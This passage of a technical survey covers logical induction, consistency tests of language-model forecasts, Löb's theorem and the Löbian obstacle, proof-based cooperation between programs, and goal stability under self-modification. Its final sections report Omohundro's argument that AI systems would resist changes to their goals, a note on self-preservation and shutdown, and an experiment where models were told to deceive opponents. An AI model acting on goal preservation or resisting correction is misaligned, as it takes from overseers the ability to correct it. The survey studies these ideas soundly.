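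The limit on gains keeps the residual of each accepted price at or below 2^(−n/2) on day n, which is about 0.001 on day 20. The proof needs only this bound, so the prices don't have to be near an exact fixed point. In some earlier examples, a small residual was not enough.

Exhaustive search is extremely slow, since 20 sentences priced in whole tenths already have about 7 × 10²⁰ possible price lists. No method is likely to be fast for every possible trader. Given any continuous map F from the cube to itself, a trader that buys F(V) − V shares at prices V turns the price-setting map into F. A method that was fast for every trader would therefore also find approximate Brouwer fixed points quickly, and finding them is PPAD-complete.

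### An example with one sentence and one trader

Suppose the market has one sentence and one trader, which values a share at 40 cents. At price p it buys 3(0.4 − p) shares, so the map is

fix(p) = 1.2 − 2p, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1

The only fixed point is 0.4, where the trader buys nothing. The map has slope −2 there, so the fixed point is repelling. Applying the map repeatedly from 0.5 gives 0.2, 0.8, then 0 and 1 alternating forever, so the algorithm has to search for the price instead.

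Suppose the search tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and 2/5 in that order. On day 2 the market accepts the first price at which the trader can gain at most $0.25. At a price of 0 the trader would buy 1.2 shares and gain $1.20 if the sentence were true, and at 1 it would sell 1.8 shares and gain $1.80 if the sentence were false, so both prices fail. At 1/2 it would sell 0.3 shares and could gain at most $0.15, so the market accepts 1/2. On day 3 the limit falls to $0.125. The possible gains of $0.15 at 1/2 and $0.133 at 1/3 are now too large, and the search continues to 2/5, the exact fixed point.

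If a trader buys one share at any price, the fixed-point price is $1, so the trader pays $1 for a share that may turn out to be worthless. If its budget is $1, the trader loses all of it in any plausible world where the sentence is false, so it never trades again unless a proof has already ruled those worlds out.

### Patterns that the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property of logical inductors by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it. For instance, they prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader would have to limit its holdings, because buying many more shares in every cycle than in the last would make its possible losses unlimited.

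In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a price of 1, and sentences that the theory refutes have a price of 0. If two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1, and two inductors that list the traders in different orders can give these sentences different limiting prices.

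Logical inductors learn patterns long before the proofs arrive, whereas a simpler procedure could reach the right prices for theorems by waiting for each proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, one can quickly write down the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take centuries. The price of the nth claim on day n tends to 1, because otherwise a trader could buy these claims cheaply and wait for the proofs. When no efficient method can predict which claims in a sequence are true, the prices settle on the overall frequency of true claims, such as 10% for claims that certain very distant digits of π are 7.

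Calibration has a more complicated guarantee. Suppose the theory can prove or refute every sentence in a sequence, and the market prices infinitely many of them near 80%. The share of true sentences among those priced near 80% keeps returning to about 80%, so if it converges, it converges to about 80%. It may not converge if, for example, sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of π decides whether each group is all true or all false. A price of 50% is reasonable for each of these sentences, but if the fourth group is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that group are true. Prices can therefore look badly calibrated most of the time even when no efficient method could have done better.

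### Sentences about their own prices

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. If that price were 0.7 or less for infinitely many n, each of those sentences would be true, and buyers would gain at least 30 cents a share. If it were 0.9 or more for infinitely many n, those sentences would be false, and sellers would gain at least 90 cents a share. The same argument works for any fixed gap from 0.8, so the price of χₙ on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows. A similar sentence in the earlier account of probabilistic truth also had a probability equal to its threshold.

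The price can't be exactly 0.8 every day, because every χ would then be false and a trader could sell worthless shares for 80 cents each. Instead, the fraction of days on which the price is slightly below 0.8 must keep returning to about 80%. A trader could profit by telling those days apart from the others, but its trades vary continuously with the price, so they are almost the same at 0.7999999 as at 0.8. Each χ is still either true or false, and its price moves towards 1 or 0 once the deductive process has settled which.

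Other sentences about prices have more than one self-consistent price. If a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is above 0.5, a price near 1 makes it true and a price near 0 makes it false, so traders have almost nothing to gain at either price. The criterion doesn't determine which of these prices the market reaches, so that depends on the traders and the order of the search.

Logical inductors also have accurate probabilities about their own current prices, except very close to a threshold, and they trust their later prices. Today's price for a sentence tends to equal today's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. The self-trust theorem goes further. Let I be 0 if the later price of φ is at most p and 1 if it is clearly above p, with a continuous rise in between. Then, with an error that vanishes as n grows,

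today's expectation of (φ × I) ≥ p × today's expectation of I

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For example, if p is 0.95 and today's expectation of I is 0.2, the left-hand side is at least about 0.19. Roughly, if the inductor learned that its later price would be above 95%, it would already give φ a probability of at least 95%.

The theorem would be false if the function I jumped from 0 to 1 at p. Suppose φ is true exactly when its later price is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not trust the later price. With a continuous I, the inductor can trust its later prices in general and still handle this exception. Löb's theorem limits a formal theory's trust in its own proofs much more severely.

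### Daily prices and long-run guarantees

Every day, the algorithm finds an approximate fixed point after a finite search, so the combined trader cannot gain much from that day's trade. The day's prices can still be far from the truth, or even inconsistent with each other.

The proof gives only a weak short-run guarantee. The combined trader gains less than $1 in total, and the other versions lose at most $2, so a trader in position k with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For position 30 and a budget of $1, this is about $6.4 billion, enough for the trader to profit from the same ten-cent pricing error every day for 64 billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion implies nothing about the prices on any particular day.

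No improvement to the algorithm can provide a general, computable rate at which the prices of theorems approach 100%. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any percentage below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price must exceed that percentage if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether its price ever fails to exceed one of these percentages after the calculated day. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and the check would eventually rule out any other sentence, because its limiting price is below 100%. The test would therefore always finish, which is impossible because no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

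*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of ideal prediction, which is a standard for thinking about practical methods rather than a method to run. They suggest that weaker traders, such as those limited to linear time, would give a faster inductor that recognizes fewer patterns.

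### Other guarantees from similar methods

Much stronger guarantees are possible for a narrower task. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey a method that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, and which includes the K29 algorithm described earlier. K29 chooses each forecast p so that, whatever the outcome y, the new error cannot reinforce the total of past errors, S(p):

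(y − p) × S(p) ≤ 0

This is the logical inductor's condition for a single sentence, with S as the trader's demand. There is only one price to find, so repeatedly halving the interval finds it quickly. For one test with weights between −1 and 1, the average error is at most 0.01 after 10,000 outcomes. The forecaster achieves this by fixing a limited set of tests in advance and learning each outcome before the next forecast. A logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader, and may wait longer for a proof than any computable bound.

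Logical induction also doesn't tell an agent what to do, or even which sentences to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. The agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. Repeated testing would help the agent from the fixed-point decision theory example, which published a 90% chance of a bank run forever because it never tried publishing 10%. Oesterheld also characterizes the strategies that such agents can converge to when they play against each other.

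In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction depends on a chosen formal theory and ignores the connection between a general claim and its instances. For example, a logical inductor may become confident of every instance of "all numbers have property P" without its price for the general claim approaching 1. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this limitation because no computable method can both generalize in this way and be coherent in the limit.

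Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose shares that work like options. The owner of a share in "some number has property P" can choose a finite set of numbers and exchange the share for one in the claim that at least one of them has P. For "all numbers have property P", the opponent chooses the set, and the owner must accept a share in the claim that every number in it has P. A trader's demand for each sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never rises as that price rises, so the market can set prices one at a time, without Brouwer's theorem. However, traders no longer have an incentive to bid as high as their own probability that the sentence is true.

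### Can traders exploit a language model?

A trained network has no step that lists traders and sets prices they cannot exploit. A network with fixed weights cannot be a logical inductor. If it gives a theorem a probability of 90%, a trader can wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining ten cents each time. To prevent this, the network would have to assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the theory refutes, which no program can do for arithmetic. The convergence and self-trust theorems therefore don't apply to a fixed network. A network that keeps learning could in principle satisfy the logical induction criterion, but nobody has proved that ordinary training produces such a network.

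Researchers can still measure how much a trader could gain from a network's inconsistencies. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats a model's forecasts as prices in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule, and calculates the largest profit a trader can guarantee. A forecaster fails if this profit is at least 0.01. A forecaster that gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite just fails, because the trader is guaranteed 0.0102. Forecasts of 99% and 11% also add up to 110%, but they guarantee the trader about 0.057, because the logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

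*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits traders to small sets of logically related claims and tests small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Probabilities from questions in a single format were close to consistent, but traders could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting inconsistencies between formats, or between a claim and its negation. For example, a model that gives 65% to both a claim and its negation allows a profit of this size.

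Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary language-model training can cause such inconsistencies even when it produces a perfect predictor. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognizable style. A perfect predictor might give the claim 60% when asked in the first style and 40% when asked in the second. A trader can sell a share in the claim at 60 cents, buy one at 40 cents and keep the 20-cent difference whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the inconsistency, because the training never compares the two answers.

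Adding a trader to the training cut the profit available from negations about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern that the training hadn't included. But half of the runs ended with uninformative answers, which can happen because a model can pass the negation test by assigning every claim a probability of 50%. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task. In a separate experiment, the trader learned to find inconsistencies by itself, and the benefits carried over only partly to the 7-billion-parameter model.

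These tests cover far fewer strategies than the logical induction criterion, because checking full consistency is NP-complete and so probably can't be done efficiently. They are stricter in one respect, because they apply to the model's current probabilities, and even a logical inductor's current probabilities might fail them. Passing them doesn't establish accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that almost perfect consistency came with almost complete confidence on most questions, and that the training did not reduce factual errors. A model that assigns 100% probability to a false claim and 0% to its negation is perfectly consistent, so only a trader who knows the facts could profit from it.

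## Proof-based self-trust and cooperation

A logical inductor can trust its later prices in general, as long as small errors near a threshold don't matter. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents a formal theory from trusting its own proofs in the same way. The theorem also allows programs that read each other's code to cooperate in games where players would normally defect.

### Löb's theorem

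Let T be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence stating that T has a proof of A. Löb's theorem states that

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A together make a proof of B.
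- T proves □A → □□A, because T can carry out the argument for the first fact itself.

Assume that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A, or "if I am provable, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → A), because L implies □L → A, and T can prove that it does.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), by the second fact.
3. □L → □A, because □L implies □□L.
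4. □L → A, because □A implies A by assumption.
5. L, because line 4 is equivalent to L.
6. □L, because T has just proved L.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts that Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. If H is equivalent to □H in T, then T proves □H → H, so T proves H by Löb's theorem. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, has no proof in T if T is consistent.

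Let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □A → A amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More generally, T proves "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it already proves A.

### Why a program cannot approve its own copy

Suppose a program manages a bank's reserves and makes a transfer only if the theory T proves that the transfer is safe. It could hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but its rule requires it to prove first that the handover is safe.

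The program can prove that the successor will make a transfer b only if □(b is safe). To conclude that b is safe, it also needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every transfer that the successor might make. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for transfers that T already proves safe. The program would therefore have to find all the successor's proofs in advance, which leaves little reason to build a successor. If everything T proves is true, the successor is in fact safe, but T cannot prove this in general.

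*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this problem the Löbian obstacle. It calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which can do the same in turn. Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback.

A program can use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T together with the axiom □A → A for every sentence A, where □A means that T proves A. A program that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Repeating the construction gives T₂, T₃ and so on. However, each successor has a weaker theory than the program before it, so a chain that starts with T₁₀ and drops one level at each handover allows only ten handovers.

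Programs can keep the same theory if they prove a weaker claim. The theory gains a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and axioms stating that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about κ, the claim is true of κ − 1. The program then has to prove that the bank will stay solvent for κ months. A successor that takes over next month acts only on a proof of solvency for κ months from then. From this, the program can use the axioms to conclude only that the bank will stay solvent for κ − 1 months after the handover, but the current month brings the total to κ. Handovers can continue indefinitely, but the program can establish solvency only for an unspecified period. The theory can't prove that κ is above 0, because it would then prove its own consistency.

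Ahrenbach studies the obstacle using logics of knowledge and belief, in which □A means that an agent knows or believes A. Standard logics of knowledge have the axiom □A → A, since nobody can know a falsehood. If the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows everything, including contradictions. The most common logic of belief fails similarly. It assumes that agents never believe a contradiction, which leads to a proof that they do believe one.

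Ahrenbach proposes weakening the axioms. Without □A → □□A, for example, line 3 of the proof fails, but an agent may then believe something without believing that it believes it. Dropping this axiom isn't possible for a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic, because arithmetic proves □A → □□A.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who do this. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve their successors, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents give up certainty, since they can approve a successor that might make a mistake.

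### Two programs that look for proofs

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma submit programs to choose for them whether to cooperate or defect, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and if one player switches to a defecting program, the other player's CliqueBot defects too. But a single extra space in one program's code would end the cooperation. A program that simulates its opponent doesn't need identical code, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

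Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Take two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both sentences, so PA also proves

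□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with this result.

Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots. They would both defect if neither found a proof that the other cooperates, but the theorem shows that such a proof exists. The same argument, with the actions exchanged, leads to mutual defection between two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect.

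If PA proves only true sentences, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it passes up a gain. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

- a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it
- a proof in PA+1 that its opponent will defect against DefectBot, which always defects

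PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails. A proof that some search in PA fails is also a proof that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is as safe from exploitation as FairBot.

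### Why there is only one outcome

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, meaning that a formula describes the behaviour of each and refers to an opponent's action only inside a □. Barasz and colleagues use a standard fixed-point theorem of provability logic, the logic of □. If p appears in a formula φ(p) only inside a □, then p ↔ φ(p) has a solution, and PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Without the □, uniqueness can fail, since every sentence solves p ↔ p, and so can existence, since no sentence solves p ↔ not p.

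One can calculate the solution level by level. At level 0, every statement of the form □A counts as true. At each higher level, □A counts as true if A is true at all lower levels. The actions eventually stop changing, and the programs take those final actions.

| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
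| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

For example, "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true at level 0, so FairBot's entry there is "cooperate". DefectBot's entry is "defect" at every level, so the statement is false from level 1 on.

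The calculation also shows why the solution is unique. An action at one level depends only on lower levels, so if two guesses about the actions agree below level n, the actions that follow from them also agree at level n. If the distance between two guesses is defined as 1/2ⁿ, where n is the first level at which they differ, each application of the map at least halves that distance. The map is therefore a contraction, and by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point. Brouwer's theorem allows several fixed points and gives no practical way to find them.

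Knowing that each pair of programs has a unique outcome isn't enough to decide which program to submit. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently towards at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so no modal agent is best against all others. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (*Modal Combat*) finds that matching pennies between modal agents has no Nash equilibrium, even if players can randomize over agents. Whatever mixture one player submits, the other has a reply that almost always wins. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because players can choose from infinitely many modal agents.

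### Searches of limited length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such bounded searches. Suppose the theory proves, for every k, that if A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then A(k) is true. Then A(k) is provable for every sufficiently large k.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols. It can cooperate with itself if a proof within that limit shows that its own search will succeed. Such a proof can establish the result of the search without listing every step. It must include the number k, which takes only about log k symbols to write, so for large k the proof fits within the limit.

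Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this and many other outcomes in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also determined, for their proof system, what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so either both programs find the proof they search for or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot defected, which is impossible because the system proves only true sentences. Therefore neither finds a proof, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

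Outcomes are harder to determine when a program cooperates only because its proof search has failed. Against such a program, DupocBot has to prove within k symbols that a search of up to k symbols finds nothing. In the cases that Duclaux and colleagues left open, such a proof would let the theory prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about that length. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. PrudentBot avoids the corresponding problem by using a stronger theory, but the programs here can only search for longer proofs.

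Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose among eight fixed programs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator −1. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate; in the second, both always defect; and in the third, both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. They also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common over time. Every population reached full cooperation under their assumed answer to the open question about proof length, and 95.9% did under the opposite answer.

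### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. His lemma states that

if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x

The proof takes five lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by applying the first two facts about provability to line 1.
3. □x → x, because □(□x → x) implies x by assumption.
4. □(□x → x), because T has just proved □x → x.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

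The proof doesn't use a self-referential sentence L or the principle □A → □□A. It would therefore still work for an agent that avoids the Löbian obstacle by giving up that principle.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, lets x be the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates" and calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that everyone will cooperate if it is provable that they will. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. The group then meets the condition of Payor's lemma, so everyone cooperates. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the resulting proofs are roughly a third as long or complex as those that use Löb's theorem.

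A defector can't exploit this rule if the theory proves only true sentences. By Löb's theorem, if the theory proves that the group is trustworthy, it also proves that everyone cooperates, which it can't do when someone in the group defects.

### When programs know less about each other

These results require each program to have its opponent's exact code and enough time to search for proofs. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so rather than run the searches, Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do.

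They also examined what happens when programs have less information about their opponents. Each of the eight programs receives only a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. When the threshold was 80% and the information came from opponents' behavior, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed only once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. From that point on, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. These figures depend on which eight programs were chosen and on the same assumption about proof length.

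### Language models as readers of code

Early programs that read each other's code without using proofs did poorly. In a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored it and played at random, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. Language models may be better at reading code than those early programs were.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also scrambled the other names in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness.

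This accuracy might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates only if a model classifies the opponent as the same kind of program, and the model is right with probability q, independently for each player. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma example (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also use, each player's average payoff is 1 + 3q − q². A player who switched to a program that always defects would average 5 − 4q. The original program does better than always defecting once q exceeds about 63%, and at 88% it averages 2.87, compared with 1.48 for always defecting. But the test used strategies from a public library, and an opponent could write code meant to mislead the model.

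Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received the opponent's code as input. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both models wrote a new program after being able to see the opponent's previous one, and the new programs played ten rounds. The researchers told some models to avoid deception, some to deceive where useful, and some only to maximize their payoff. They ran each experiment ten times, with both the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

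The deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. None of the programs had to prove anything about its opponent. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, although the models kept adapting to what they had seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple programs that reciprocate the opponent's past moves. Such programs can reward and punish over ten rounds without reading any code, so cooperation in this experiment is weak evidence for program equilibrium.

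In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini alternated between two agents, reading one agent's code and writing the best reply it could for the other. The agents quickly reached the best outcome in three small coordination games, where both agents always received the same payoff and so had no reason to betray each other. Their results in a harder food-gathering game were unstable.

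Glass replaced code with short plain-language descriptions of strategies. One player, the dictator, sees the recipient's strategy and then either splits 60 units of money equally with the recipient or keeps it all. For each of the 81 ordered pairs of nine strategies, Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision for 79 pairs and Claude Fable 5 for 78. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest, and keeping everything scored lowest.

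Glass then simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but under strong selection there were two attracting ones. About 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended at the fixed point where strategies that always share had almost disappeared, and the rest ended at the other, where they survived.

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and keeping are both consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem doesn't determine the outcome, because Mirror's rule refers directly to what the other player would do, whereas FairBot's refers to what FairBot can prove. Under the rulings of all three models, Mirror shares with its copy, but the opposite ruling would fit the text equally well.

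## Goals and decision rules that survive self-modification

The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor. An agent that could judge successors reliably would still have to decide which one it preferred. The successor map T describes that choice:

T(A) = the agent that A would choose to become, judging by A's own goals and beliefs

An agent A is reflectively consistent if it is a fixed point of T, meaning that it would not choose to replace its own goals or decision rule. Other changes don't count, so an agent that only gives itself a faster processor is still a fixed point. Reflective consistency depends partly on the agent's situation, because T(A) depends on which changes are possible, what A believes and what others know about A.

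*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes self-modification as a map, T, from programs to programs. The usual fixed-point theorems are of little use for analyzing T. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map, but changing one character of a program can change everything it does. If T is computable, Kleene's recursion theorem, a diagonal result, guarantees a program that behaves exactly as its successor does. But that program may be useless, such as one that runs forever without output. Arguments about stable goals therefore start from what agents would choose.

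### Why an agent would keep its goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. He represents a goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent compares possible successors by how much U it expects each to produce. A successor that maximizes U will usually produce more of it than one that maximizes something else, so the agent keeps U. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, gives the example of an arsonist who tries to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent refuses because it judges the proposal by what would happen to the books.

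The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent judges the future by its present goal, not by the goal it would have after the change.
- It acts as if it maximizes a single utility function. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become like this, because inconsistent preferences are costly. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever.
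- It can predict how a change to its code would affect its goal.
- Its goal concerns the outside world. An agent that wanted its stored utility function to equal zero would have to rewrite that function.
- Storing the goal costs little. Otherwise the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- Nobody rewards or punishes it for having the goal.

The last assumption can easily fail when other agents can read the agent's code. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals, because a visible commitment to retaliate deters attacks. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to value ecosystems instead. Obeying may then produce the most paperclips.

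Some philosophers think the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires make agents more likely, but not certain, to preserve their desires. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping its goals as a whole.

### Stability without safety

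Omohundro's argument hardly depends on what the goal is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) discusses it alongside Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If both are right, an agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to compute digits of π are equally stable. The fact that an agent would keep its goal is therefore no evidence that the goal is good.

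T is then close to the identity map on goals, which leaves every point where it is. None of the identity map's fixed points attracts or repels nearby points, so nothing corrects a mistake. Suppose we measure the difference between an agent's goal and the intended one as a number, and each handover to a successor adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If every agent preserves the goal it received, errors included, the standard deviation of the difference after 100 handovers is 10. If every agent instead removes a tenth of the error it inherited, the standard deviation never exceeds about 2.3.

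### Newcomb's problem

An agent can also want to replace its decision rule while keeping its goal. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as follows. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already filled the boxes. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

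Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected outcome. Taking both boxes can't change their contents and always adds $1,000, so a causal agent takes both. Since the predictor usually foresees this, the agent wins $11,000 on average, while an agent that predictably takes one box averages $990,000.

If a causal agent can rewrite its decision rule before the predictor examines it, becoming a one-boxer will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. The agent gains $979,000 on average from this change, so causal decision theory is not a fixed point of T in this situation. Once the prediction has been made, the same change would cost the agent $1,000, so it keeps its rule.

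Now suppose that one predictor examines the agent on Monday and another on Wednesday, and that the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. It will adopt a rule that takes both of Monday's boxes but only one of Wednesday's. This earns $1,001,000 on average, while an agent that had predictably one-boxed all along would average $1,980,000. The new rule can be a fixed point, because on Tuesday the agent would also want to prevent itself from undoing the change. The rule a causal agent ends up with therefore depends on when it can first rewrite itself.

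### What reflective consistency says about rationality

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a rival rule, functional decision theory. Under this rule, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function and picks the output that would have the best results given everywhere the function is computed, including in a predictor's model of the agent. An agent that follows the rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem, whether or not it could have rewritten itself beforehand.

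Critics of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem compare it to giving up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Abstaining there is pointless because it doesn't remove the lesion. But a causal agent that could bind itself in advance would commit to taking one box and would refuse to commit to abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from these preferences that the two problems differ in a way that matters for decisions.

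Blackmail gives a similar result. A blackmailer can start a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A causal agent pays once the program is running, although it would earlier have paid to bind itself to refuse. A functional agent refuses, so an accurate blackmailer doesn't start the program. If she sometimes starts it by mistake against agents that refuse, refusing is still cheaper on average than paying, as long as this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

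Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional decision theory is, as far as they know, reflectively stable in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. The restriction is necessary because if a mind reader paid $1,000,000 only to agents that used some other decision rule, an agent using functional decision theory would have a reason to switch. They have no formal definition of fairness, so the claim is a conjecture.

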